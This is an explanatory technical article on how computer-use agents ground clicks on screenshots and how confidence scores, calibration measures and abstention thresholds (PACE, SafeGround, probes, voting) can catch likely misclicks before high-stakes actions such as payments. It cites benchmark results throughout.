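# Confidence scores, zoom checks and abstention before high-stakes clicks by computer-use agents

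## How an agent chooses where to click, and how the click misses

A computer-use agent is a program, built on an AI model, that operates a computer by looking at the screen, moving the pointer, clicking and typing. Many such agents receive the screen only as a screenshot, and to click, they output a point on it. Grounding is the step of turning an instruction such as "click Save" into that point. The model that does this, called the grounding model, is sometimes the agent itself and sometimes a separate component used only for grounding.

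An agent can pick the wrong point to click. Usually a wrong click wastes a few seconds, but some controls delete a file, send a message or pay a bill, and a wrong click on one of these high-stakes controls may be hard or impossible to undo. To guard against this, the agent can estimate how likely a click is to hit its target and, when that likelihood is low, look again or ask the user before clicking.

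### From instruction to mouse event

*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of where wrong clicks land, gives the example of an agent handling an invoice for a user who wants to see the details before paying. The screen shows two buttons, "Review details" and "Pay now".

The software around the model first takes a screenshot, say 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high. The model may receive a smaller copy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interface shrinks large images to 1,568 pixels on the longer side, which leaves a 40-pixel button about 16 pixels wide. Given the image and the instruction, the model writes two numbers as text. Depending on the model, these are pixels, fractions of the screen's width and height, or positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The software converts them to screen pixels, so (0.62,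 0.41) becomes the pixel 2,381 across and 886 down. It then sends the operating system a mouse press and release at that pixel, with no record of which button the model was aiming at, and whatever element is there receives the click.

Converting the model's coordinates into a screen position can also cause errors. If the software misreads the units, it can send the pointer to the wrong corner even when the model has read the screen perfectly. When Kumar and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for fractions, it answered in pixels on about one call in ten, until a longer prompt and a stricter parser cut the rate to about 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro mixed fractions and pixels within a single answer on about a tenth of its clicks. The parser discarded those answers, a crude but easy safeguard.

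Whether a click is correct is a simple matter of geometry. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, write the rule as a function of the predicted point ŷ and the region B* that the target occupies:

A(ŷ, B*) = 1 if ŷ lies in B*, and 0 otherwise.

A click on the edge of the button scores the same as one in the middle. For models that output a box instead of a point, testers commonly use the centre of the box as the click point.

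Wang and colleagues observe that grounding models typically return only a point, with no indication of when it is unreliable. The model outputs a pair of coordinates whether the target is a large, obvious button or an icon it could not find.

### Four kinds of miss

Under the hit rule, every miss scores zero. That is much too coarse for someone worried about a "Pay now" button, so it helps to separate four cases.

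In a near miss, the click lands on blank space beside "Review details". Usually nothing happens, and the agent can notice this from the next screenshot. But agents don't always recover. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail in graphical interfaces, includes error cases in which agents repeatedly click the same intended area while the screen stays unchanged. These clicks waste time but don't trigger a payment.

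A neighbour hit has the same cause and can have a far worse effect. For example, the model aims at "Review details" but clicks some pixels away, on "Pay now". Interfaces often group controls by topic, which puts harmless ones next to harmful ones. In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) mention in passing that a "new" button typically sits near the "delete" button, as a clue for finding the target. The same layout means that a click meant for "new" can land on "delete".

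In a wrong choice, the model picks the wrong element and clicks it accurately, so better aim would not help. It may wrongly take "Pay now" to be the button the instruction meant, or pick the wrong row in a list of files with identical delete icons. This is not a misclick in the strict sense of a click that lands outside the element the agent meant to hit. Researchers make similar distinctions. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* counts a failure as a grounding error only if the model's reasoning names the right target, and *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a test of how easily grounding models break, lists clicks on the wrong part of the right element separately from the selection of a related but incorrect element.

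In the remaining case, the target is not on the screen, so any click is wrong. For example, "Review details" may be on another tab, but the model still returns a point because it normally gives no other kind of answer. Developers can train models to refuse in this situation. Otherwise, if "Pay now" is the closest match on the screen to the instruction, the model is likely to click it.

Three of the four kinds of miss (the neighbour hit, the wrong choice and the absent-target click) can do harm near a delete or pay button. Zhang and colleagues collected 161,640 predictions from ten openly available models on five datasets, used an automatic detector to mark the elements on each screenshot, and sorted the wrong clicks by where they fell. Averaged over the models, 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element, depending on the dataset, so harmless near misses on blank space were the minority.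 Clicks scattered at random outside the target would have hit another element only 23% to 39% of the time.

The models also tend to click the same wrong elements. Among examples that at least two models got wrong, 55% to 79% contained an element that two or more of them had clicked. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that a click is correct than it seems, which limits the use of a second model to catch errors.

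Clicks on elements outside a rectangle three times the target's width and height were consistently the most common error. Some of these may be bad aim rather than a wrong choice of element, because the rectangle scales with the target. For an icon 20 pixels wide, it ends 20 pixels from the icon's edge, so a click two icons away in a toolbar counts as far. Zhang and colleagues also found errors packed more densely near the target than elsewhere, in every model and dataset. Both bad aim and bad choice cause misses, and a click's position does not always show which one did. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical software, treats far misses as wrong choices when its other categories do not explain them.

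The share of misses that activate something is lower than the headline share that land on something, because the detector marked text as well as icons, and some of these "elements" will be labels that do nothing when clicked. The study does not measure the difference. Human reviewers confirmed 92 of 100 clicks that the software had classed as off target. An AI model reviewed 500 of the wrong-element cases and judged that only the annotated target fitted the instruction in 94% of them. In the rest, the annotation was at fault or either click would have worked. The study left out absent targets, so it gives no rate for them. None of these limitations comes close to reversing the finding.

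Choosing a more accurate model does not always reduce clicks on wrong elements. On one hard benchmark, GUI-Libra-8B was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% against 49.7%), but it also clicked wrong elements more often (38.2% of all predictions against 33.0%).

### How often models hit

Four benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this field. Each pairs screenshots with instructions and marks the target.

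ScreenSpot-v2, the easy benchmark, is a revision of ScreenSpot, which has over 1,200 instructions for phones, desktops and the web, according to LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot* page. Li and colleagues criticize ScreenSpot for using crops of the full screen, in which targets fill 2.01% of the image on average. In 2025, *MMBench-GUI* already described the benchmark as nearly saturated.

Li and colleagues' ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-screen image, from 23 professional applications across three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience using the software recorded them during their regular work, mostly on large monitors. The average target fills 0.07% of the screen, equivalent to a square about 76 pixels wide on a 3,840 by 2,160 display. The best grounding model at the time scored 18.9%.

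OSWorld-G covers desktop software. It has 510 examples, plus others in which the target is missing and the right answer is to refuse. UI-Vision also focuses on the desktop, and Zhang and colleagues used 5,479 of its examples. Kumar and colleagues describe UI-Vision's element-grounding part as reasoning-heavy.

Kumar and colleagues ran seven models on all four as groundwork for Argus, their comparison of confidence scores. Each model made one prediction per screenshot, without tools or zoom. Each figure is the share of clicks that were correct. The first four models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

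| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.883 | 0.274 | 0.341 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.927 | 0.447 | 0.535 | 0.282 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.878 | 0.407 | 0.513 | 0.214 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.955 | 0.583 | 0.659 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.870 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0.485 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.363 | 0.369 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.447 | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.444 |

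The most important pattern in the table is the drop from the first column to the second. GPT-5.4, for example, hits 87% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2 and 37% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The bottom two rows show how the models did under this protocol, but they are a poor guide to what the models can do. It is hard to believe that Gemini 3.1 Pro is half as good as a small open model at finding ordinary buttons. Its answers in mixed units were discarded, but they made up only about a tenth of its clicks, too few to explain the gap.

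The newest models do far better. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 92.7% for that model on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These figures come from OpenAI, which was comparing its own models with a competitor's. If they are accurate, Astra still misses about one target in fourteen.

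The scores of 37% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for Astra don't establish that accuracy rose by that much between the two models, because ScreenSpot-Pro scores also depend on test conditions. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 itself scores 85.4%, almost 49 points higher, when it may crop and enlarge the image repeatedly with a Python tool. Even two results marked "no tools" may differ in how long the model could reason, and OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting. Prompts and image sizes matter too. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 40.7% in the table above, where every model got a matched prompt, and 49.7% in the tests of Zhang and colleagues, who used its official configuration. That nine-point difference is larger than the gap between many rival models. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same test, and only a score measured with the prompt, image size and tools that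 an agent will use is relevant to that agent.

A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the four benchmarks, as their makers and users describe them, was built around high-stakes controls. Li and colleagues chose screens for resolution and realism and labelled each target as text or icon; they list no selection criterion based on what a click would do. The set still includes some dangerous targets, since one of their worked examples is "delete file or folder". But the labels do not mark whether a dangerous control sits next to the target, so they cannot be used to count neighbour hits that do damage. Wang and colleagues say they picked ScreenSpot-Pro to test reliability in high-stakes scenarios. The benchmark is hard, but its hard targets are not necessarily high-stakes. A tiny icon in a drawing program, for example, is difficult to hit but usually harmless to miss. OpenAI does report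 an internal safety benchmark for computer use, on which Astra scores 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.0% (lower is better), but it publishes one rate per model and does not separate bad decisions from badly placed clicks.

### Discrimination, calibration and abstention

A click's coordinates don't indicate how likely it is to hit its target, so a confidence score has to be added. This is a number meant to be higher when a hit is more likely; an uncertainty score is the reverse. A confidence score can be good in one respect and bad in another.

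Suppose an agent proposes ten clicks, with confidence scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82. The clicks scored 0.93, 0.88 and 0.82 miss, and the other seven hit.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks hits above misses. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random hit gets a higher score than a random miss, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The seven hits and three misses here form 21 hit-miss pairs. Three hits outrank the miss at 0.93, six outrank the one at 0.88, and all seven outrank the one at 0.82. So 16 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

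Scores are calibrated when they match the hit rate, so that nine in ten clicks scored 0.9 hit. These ten scores average 0.91, but only 70% of the clicks hit, so the agent is overconfident by 0.21 on average. Subtracting 0.21 from every score would make the average match the hit rate without changing the order of the scores, so the AUROC would stay the same. Full calibration requires agreement at every score level, which ten clicks are too few to check. A user needs calibration to know the chance of an accidental payment, but discrimination is enough to decide which clicks to check first.

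Abstention means not executing the predicted click, whether the agent then stops, asks the user or passes the case to a stronger model. It requires a threshold, the score above which the agent may click without a further check. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent executes seven clicks, six of which hit. The error rate among executed clicks falls from 30% to 14%, but the agent holds back one good click, scored 0.85, along with two bad ones. This error rate is still too high for a user whose risk level is 10%, meaning that at most one executed click in ten may be wrong. If the miss at 0.93 lands on "Pay now", the agent still makes the payment at a threshold of 0.90. Preventing this requires raising the threshold to 0.94, where the agent executes three clicks and holds back four good ones.

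## Computing a confidence score for a click

Software can compute a confidence score in several ways, depending on its access to the model. Some scores use the probabilities the model assigns to each digit of a single prediction. Others use the model's internal state. If neither is accessible, software can run the model several times on the same screenshot and measure how well the clicks agree. A model can also write its confidence as part of its answer, but this has separate faults, covered in the next section.

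### Average token probability

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a digit. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Grounding usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token. A model that writes the x-coordinate 612 one digit at a time first assigns probabilities to the digits 0 to 9 for the hundreds place. After writing 6, it does the same for the tens place, then the units.

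The simplest confidence score is the average probability of the tokens in the answer:

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_T are their probabilities. The score takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already calculated every number in it.

The average probability over all tokens can hide uncertainty about where to click, because most tokens in the answer are not coordinates. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, of which six are coordinate digits and the rest spell out the action, brackets and punctuation. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.99. If the probability of the first digit of x then drops to 0.5, the click could easily belong in another part of the screen, but the average only falls to 0.974. Small differences in how the model words the rest of its answer can move the average by more than that without affecting where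 the click lands.

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that MAI-UI-8B, an open-weight agent, hit 94.5% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2 but 49.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Its average token probability fell only from 0.952 to 0.939.

Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them removes this dilution. In the example above, the product halves when the probability of the one digit falls to 0.5. Kumar and colleagues tested both kinds of score with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. The product had an AUROC of 0.873, against 0.837 for a score averaged over the length of the answer. However, every extra token lowers the product, including tokens unrelated to the click.

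### Peak Sharpness Score

A more targeted approach looks only at the digits. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Peak Sharpness Score that takes the order of digits into account. If a model is split between 5, 6 and 7 for a digit in a coordinate, the candidate clicks are near each other, but if it is split between 1 and 9, they are far apart. The score is meant to be high when one digit stands out and the values for the other digits fall away smoothly on both sides of it. The paper applies it to the digit that mostly determines each coordinate, such as the 7 and the 2 in "[0.71, 0.23]".

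Call the model's values for the ten digits v₀ to v₉, and let m be the highest value, at digit p. The score uses the average slope from digit 0 up to the peak (a_left) and from the peak down to digit 9 (a_right):

PSS = 4.5 × m × (p × |a_left| + (9 − p) × |a_right|) / 9

Some algebra shows that this formula does not measure smoothness. An average slope depends only on its two endpoints, because the steps in between cancel out. The left slope is (m − v₀)/p, whatever the values of the digits between 0 and p. The whole expression therefore reduces to:

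PSS = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉)/2)

In practice, the Peak Sharpness Score mostly measures how high the top value is. Only the values at the peak and the two end digits affect it. Suppose the values are probabilities and the digit 6 has 0.5. If 5 and 7 share the other half, the score is 0.25. If 2 and 4 share it instead, the score is still 0.25, although the candidate clicks are now up to four tenths of the screen apart. When the peak is at 0 or 9, the published method uses another formula, which gives much lower scores. Complete certainty scores 1 for a 5 but only 0.22 for a 9.

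The height of the peak is still informative for some models. Tao and colleagues measured the average score on ScreenSpot for hits, near misses and all other misses. With UGround-V1-2B, the averages were 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25. With ShowUI-2B, they were 0.59, 0.54 and 0.40. With Qwen2-VL-7B, they were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, which makes the score nearly useless for that model. Even for the first two models, scores within each group typically varied by about 0.3 around the average, so many misses scored higher than many hits.

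Confidence scores for hits and near misses did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is a problem for high-stakes controls, because a click that lands on "Pay now" instead of the intended control next to it is likely to score about as high as a correct click.

### Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy

In September 2026, Li, Wu and Meng published their own score, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE), which weights each coordinate digit by how far an error in it would move the click. It is designed for models that write coordinates on a fixed three-digit scale, whatever the screen size. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, changing the hundreds digit of x by one moves the click about 384 pixels, probably onto something else. Changing the units digit by one moves it about four pixels, usually within the same button.

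PACE first measures how uncertain the model is about each digit, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(d) ln p(d)

The sum runs over the tokens the model could write in that position, nearly all of the probability normally being on digits. If one digit has all the probability, H is 0. If all ten digits are equally likely, H is 2.30. PACE then takes a weighted average, with weights of 100 for hundreds, 10 for tens and 1 for units:

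PACE = −(Σ weight × H) / (Σ weight)

The sums cover the digits of both coordinates. The minus sign turns an uncertainty score into a confidence score. The example below omits it to make the arithmetic easier to follow, and uses two real predictions by the agent EvoCUA-8B in Stata, a statistics program. The tens values are worked back from the published averages.

| Click | Hundreds entropy | Tens entropy | Units entropy | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
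|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the weighted mean is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 1 × 2.29) / 111 = 0.35. The plain mean makes the correct click look more uncertain than the wrong one, and the weights reverse the order.

For the correct click, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the possible last digits, but changing that digit would barely move the click. For the wrong click, the hundreds digit had an entropy of 2.06, about what eight equally likely digits would give. Entropy was fairly low for the last two digits, but the model generated them after the hundreds digit, so their low entropy only measures confidence in those two digits assuming the hundreds digit is right.

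Tests of single digits support the weighting. Averaged over several agents, the entropy of the units digit alone had an AUROC of 0.65, the tens digit 0.77 and the hundreds digit 0.82. The exact weights make little difference. PACE gives 90% of the weight to the hundreds digit, while weights fitted to data gave it 71%, and both weightings had an average AUROC of 0.851 on the three main agents. The hundreds digit alone had an average of 0.847.

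The other digits still matter for small targets. On a 3,840-pixel screen, an error of one in the tens digit of x moves the click 38 pixels, enough to go from the centre of an average ScreenSpot-Pro target to its edge. Li, Wu and Meng isolated 619 EvoCUA-8B clicks whose predicted point and target centre were in the same hundreds cell. Among these, the tens digit was the best single predictor, with an AUROC of 0.812, and the hundreds digit was the worst, at 0.746.

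PACE gives the lower digits so little weight that it can do worse than a plain mean on near misses. For misses by less than 50 pixels, the plain mean had the higher AUROC on two of the three agents (0.832 against 0.789, and 0.802 against 0.779). For misses by 150 pixels or more, PACE had the higher AUROC on all three. This is some evidence for using equal weights when the main worry is a delete button right next to the target, though three agents are too few to be sure.

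Place value is also an imperfect guide to distance. Suppose a model is evenly split between x = 299 and x = 301. These positions are two steps apart and probably on the same button, but the hundreds digit is equally likely to be 2 or 3, which gives it an entropy of 0.69. That alone raises the weighted mean for x to at least 0.62, well above the 0.35 of the correct click in the table.

PACE needs a model that writes coordinates on a fixed scale, with each digit as a separate token. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gives coordinates in pixels, so the number of digits depends on the screen, and place weighting lowered its AUROC by 0.012 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.025 on ScreenSpot-v2. For such models, the recommended fallback is to weight all digits equally. A model that merges several digits into one token has no separate digits to weight. PACE cannot score a model whose provider hides token probabilities.

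### Probes on hidden states

A model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it processes a screenshot and writes an answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts whether the click will miss. To train one, developers run the model on screenshots with known targets, record the hidden states and label each click as a hit or a miss.

Kumar and colleagues tested two such probes, both of which use the average of the last layer's hidden states. SEP is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in that average by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. SAPLMA is a neural network with three small layers. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the better probe for each of the four open-weight models had an AUROC between 0.877 and 0.889, which is high and unusually consistent across models.

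Training a probe requires labelled data. Kumar and colleagues trained on a fifth of each benchmark, about 316 examples in the case of ScreenSpot-Pro, and tested on the rest, so the training and test screens came from the same collection. They did not test whether a probe trained on one set of applications works on another, which a developer would need to know before relying on it with unfamiliar software.

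### Voting over repeated predictions

Without access to probabilities or hidden states, software can still ask the model the same question several times. Greedy decoding would normally give the same answer every time, so the software has the model sample each token at random according to its probability. Raising a setting called temperature makes the answers vary more. The model is consistent if the clicks land close together, but if they scatter, at least some are wrong unless the target is large.

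*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes GUI-RC, a method that draws 64 predictions from a model and treats them as votes. If the model outputs boxes, each box counts as one vote for every pixel inside it. If the model outputs points, GUI-RC first expands each point into a square 50 pixels wide. It then finds the pixels with the most votes and selects the largest connected area of them. For example, if 40 of the 64 boxes overlap on part of "Review details" and the others are elsewhere, that overlap becomes the predicted region.

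The voting raised accuracy modestly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which outputs boxes, rose from 19.8% to 24.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which outputs points, rose only from 40.9% to 41.2%, perhaps because a fixed 50-pixel square is a poor guess at the size of the element. InternVL3-8B got slightly worse.

The share of votes at the peak, 40 out of 64 in this example, would make a natural confidence score. But Du and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how well that share separates hits from misses. In training, they use a related number, the average vote count inside a predicted box divided by the highest vote count anywhere. This number can't serve as a confidence score by itself, because it compares a prediction with the consensus but doesn't measure how strong the consensus is. If only 10 of the 64 predictions overlap, a box inside that overlap still scores 1, the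 maximum.

### SafeGround's three measures

SafeGround, the method by Wang and colleagues, computes an uncertainty score from repeated predictions and later compares it with a threshold. It draws ten predictions at a temperature of 1.0 and divides the image into square patches 14 pixels wide. It records the share of the ten clicks in each patch and discards any patch whose share is at most 30% of the highest share. It then joins remaining patches that share an edge into regions. Each region's score, S, is the average share over its patches.

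The regions are then ranked, so that S₁ is the highest score and S₂ the second highest. Dividing each score by the total gives proportions q₁ to q_M for the M regions. Three measures describe how divided the predictions are. (The formulas here leave out a tiny constant that prevents errors such as division by zero.)

Top-candidate ambiguity compares the two leading regions:

U_TA = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁

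It is 1 when they tie and approaches 0 when the leader is far ahead. With only one region, it is the larger of 1 − S₁ and 0.1.

Informational dispersion is the entropy of the proportions, scaled so that an even split always gives 1:

U_IE = −(Σ q ln q) / ln M

Concentration deficit is the chance that two random draws from the proportions fall in different regions:

U_CD = 1 − Σ q²

The combined uncertainty is a weighted sum:

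U = 0.6 × U_CD + 0.2 × U_IE + 0.2 × U_TA

With region scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the concentration deficit is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. The table gives the other measures and compares this case with one where a single region dominates.

| Region scores | U_TA | U_IE | U_CD | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

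These numbers only illustrate the formulas. In practice, the 30% rule would discard a region scoring 0.1 when another scores 0.6 or 0.9. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would all pass the rule and give a combined uncertainty of 0.68, while scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.51.

SafeGround measures how scattered the clicks are without using button boundaries, so its uncertainty can be too high or too low. If ten clicks land on one wide button in ten patches that don't touch, SafeGround treats the patches as competing regions and gives an uncertainty of 0.94, although every click would hit the button. Now suppose "Review details" and "Pay now" share a border, and the clicks split evenly between two touching patches, one on each side of it. SafeGround merges the patches into one region. If the dispersion measure counts as zero in that case, the uncertainty is only 0.10, although half of the clicks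 would make the payment. The second error is more dangerous because it hides a possible click on the neighbouring button.

### Test results

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGround on ScreenSpot-Pro with six models. The AUROC of its combined score ranged from 0.63 for GTA1-7B to 0.82 for GUI-Actor-2VL-7B. SafeGround had a higher AUROC than average token probability on all four models where the two could be compared, by 0.018 to 0.054. The smallest gain was for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, where ten extra predictions raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 0.802.

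Combining the three measures mainly protects against choosing a bad one. Top-candidate ambiguity was the best single measure for GTA1-7B but had an AUROC of 0.48 for GUI-Actor-2VL-7B, slightly worse than guessing. For Holo1.5-7B, concentration deficit alone did as well as the combination.

Li, Wu and Meng tested PACE against twelve other scores, including SafeGround's, on three different agents. The table shows the AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for PACE and five of the others. The last column shows how much computation each score takes relative to an ordinary prediction.

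| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, whole answer | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 | 1× |
| Average token probability, digits only | 0.837 | 0.728 | 0.850 | 1× |
| Entropy, whole answer | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 1× |
| Entropy, digits only, equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 | 1× |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 | 1× |
| SafeGround, combined | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 | 10× |

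The first two rows differ only in which tokens they include, so they test the dilution argument directly. Dilution is a real problem for some models but negligible for others. Using only the digits gave a gain of 0.073 for EvoCUA-8B and 0.034 for UGround-V1-7B. For MAI-UI-8B the gain was only 0.005, and with entropy the whole answer did slightly better than the digits.

Place weighting accounts for a small part of PACE's lead. It added 0.010, 0.031 and 0.024 over equal weights, and the gain for EvoCUA-8B was within the margin of error. Most of PACE's advantage over average token probability on that agent comes from the simpler step of restricting the score to the digits. The test also included a score labelled Peak Sharpness, which reached 0.718 to 0.826. This score was the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position, not the slope formula of Tao and colleagues.

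PACE beat SafeGround by about 0.10 to 0.15 with a tenth of the compute. This may be partly because SafeGround estimates the probabilities roughly, from ten random draws, while PACE reads them directly. If a model gives the hundreds digit a probability of 0.95, all ten draws will agree on it about 60% of the time and show none of the model's uncertainty.

Average token probability also beat SafeGround on all three agents, which is more surprising because Wang and colleagues found the opposite. The two tests had no model in common, which could explain the conflict. They also scored different clicks. Wang and colleagues judged one of the ten random predictions. If those predictions are split six to four between two buttons, the chosen click has a 40% chance of coming from the smaller group, so scatter itself causes misses. Li, Wu and Meng judged the greedy click, which doesn't depend on the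 random draws, so scatter is probably a weaker warning of a miss in their test.

In both studies, the team that designed a method found that it beat the alternatives, which is a reason to wait for outside tests. Kumar and colleagues provide a partial one for SafeGround. SafeGround calls for ten random predictions per example, but they had only five, plus three with the instruction reworded and three with the image altered. A SafeGround measure was best at ranking misses by their distance from the target in four of the five combinations of model and dataset they checked. This is little evidence of how well it separates hits from misses. Their comparison came out in June 2026, before PACE, so it doesn't cover that score.

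A good AUROC on a hard benchmark does not show that a confidence score will work when misses are rare, which matters when the score is used to guard a payment button. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, MAI-UI-8B misses only about 70 of the 1,272 targets, and PACE's AUROC for it was 0.596, not far above guessing. For the other seven agents, PACE's AUROC ranged from 0.728 to 0.837. A more accurate model therefore does not guarantee a more useful score, and its remaining errors may be harder to detect.

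The most confident clicks can be unsafe even when AUROC is good, because AUROC counts every pair of a hit and a miss equally, while a strict threshold depends only on the top of the ranking. On ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE had an AUROC of 0.822 for UI-TARS-7B-SFT, but only 46% of the most confident 5% of clicks hit, compared with 56% of the top 10%. Raising the threshold from the top 10% to the top 5% therefore made the executed clicks less accurate. EvoCUA-8B did far better, with 97.7% of its top 10% correct, but about one executed click in 43 would still be wrong even if the agent held back nine clicks in ten.

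### When a model is consistently wrong

A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so repeated predictions measure its consistency but not its accuracy. Suppose it mistakes "Pay now" for the button the instruction meant, and all ten predictions land on that button in one patch. They form a single region with a score of 1, so SafeGround gives an uncertainty of about 0.02, its lowest possible value. Ten correct predictions on "Review details" would get the same uncertainty, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Drawing a hundred predictions instead of ten would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

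Such errors are probably not rare. Zhang and colleagues found that different models often click the same wrong element, which suggests that many mistakes come from something misleading in the screen or the instruction rather than from chance. Du and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for GUI-RC, where voting can correct imprecise or biased predictions only if the model can roughly recognise the target.

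Sampling also fails when a model's answers hardly vary, whether they are right or wrong. Wang and colleagues list this as SafeGround's main limitation, and their tests at different temperatures show the effect. For Holo1.5-3B, the combined score's AUROC was 0.81 at temperature 1.0, 0.76 at 0.7 and 0.68 at 0.3. At 0.7 it matched average token probability, which needs no extra predictions.

Training can make a model's predictions more concentrated. Du and colleagues rewarded agreement among predictions, which taught the model to favour the region where its answers overlapped. Accuracy rose, but the predictions varied less, and they had to raise the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 to get useful variety for voting afterwards. A model trained this way may be right more often, but its errors may be harder to detect from disagreement among its predictions.

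Kumar and colleagues found that sampling failed completely for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the best confidence score based on agreement among five predictions had an AUROC of 0.505, about the same as guessing. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 0.817 on the same benchmark, and the 72B model reached 0.73 to 0.78 on the other three benchmarks. The failure is therefore specific to this combination of model and benchmark, and a developer could not have predicted it from the 72B model's results on the other benchmarks.

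Scores based on token probabilities also miss consistent errors. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to the digits of the wrong button, the entropy is close to zero and PACE gives a high confidence score. A probe could in principle do better, because its training labels include confident misses and it may pick up signs of error in the hidden states that the probabilities don't show. Kumar and colleagues did not report results for confident misses separately, so we don't know how many a probe would catch.

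## How overconfident grounding models are, and how to correct them

A confidence score can rank clicks well and still be far too high. A user deciding whether a click near "Pay now" is safe enough will read 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance of a miss, but on difficult screens the real chance is often closer to one in two.

### Measuring calibration

A single click either hits or misses, so one click can't show whether its score was right. Testers therefore sort many clicks into bins by confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its hit rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of clicks in each bin:

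ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − hit_b|

Here n_b is the number of clicks in bin b, N is the total number of clicks, conf_b is the bin's mean confidence and hit_b is its hit rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 clicks, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Clicks | Mean confidence | Hits | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
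| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.19. A reliability diagram plots the same data, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and hit rate on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the agent is overconfident in all three bins.

An ECE of 0.19 understates the danger for a high-stakes click, because an agent with a strict threshold only executes clicks from the top bin, where the gap is 0.30. A useless score can also have a perfect ECE. In this example 46 of the 100 clicks hit, so a model that gave every click a confidence of 0.46 would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

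### Evidence of overconfidence

MAI-UI-8B's average token probability was 0.952 on ScreenSpot-v2, which matched its hit rate, and 0.939 on ScreenSpot-Pro, which was nearly double its hit rate. Li, Wu and Meng found a similar gap on ScreenSpot-Pro for EvoCUA-8B, which had a mean confidence of 0.833 and a hit rate of 0.352. On ScreenSpot-v2, EvoCUA-8B was slightly underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.875 and a hit rate of 0.910.

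Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, so both agents have an ECE of at least 0.44 on ScreenSpot-Pro. The close match between the two averages on ScreenSpot-v2 is weaker evidence of good calibration, since overconfidence in some bins can cancel out underconfidence in others.

MAI-UI-8B looks well calibrated on easy screens largely by coincidence. Its confidence score barely changes with difficulty, so it can match the hit rate at only one level of difficulty. A developer who tested this agent on ordinary phone and web screens and then used it in AutoCAD might read a score of 0.94 as near certainty when the click had about a 50% chance of being correct.

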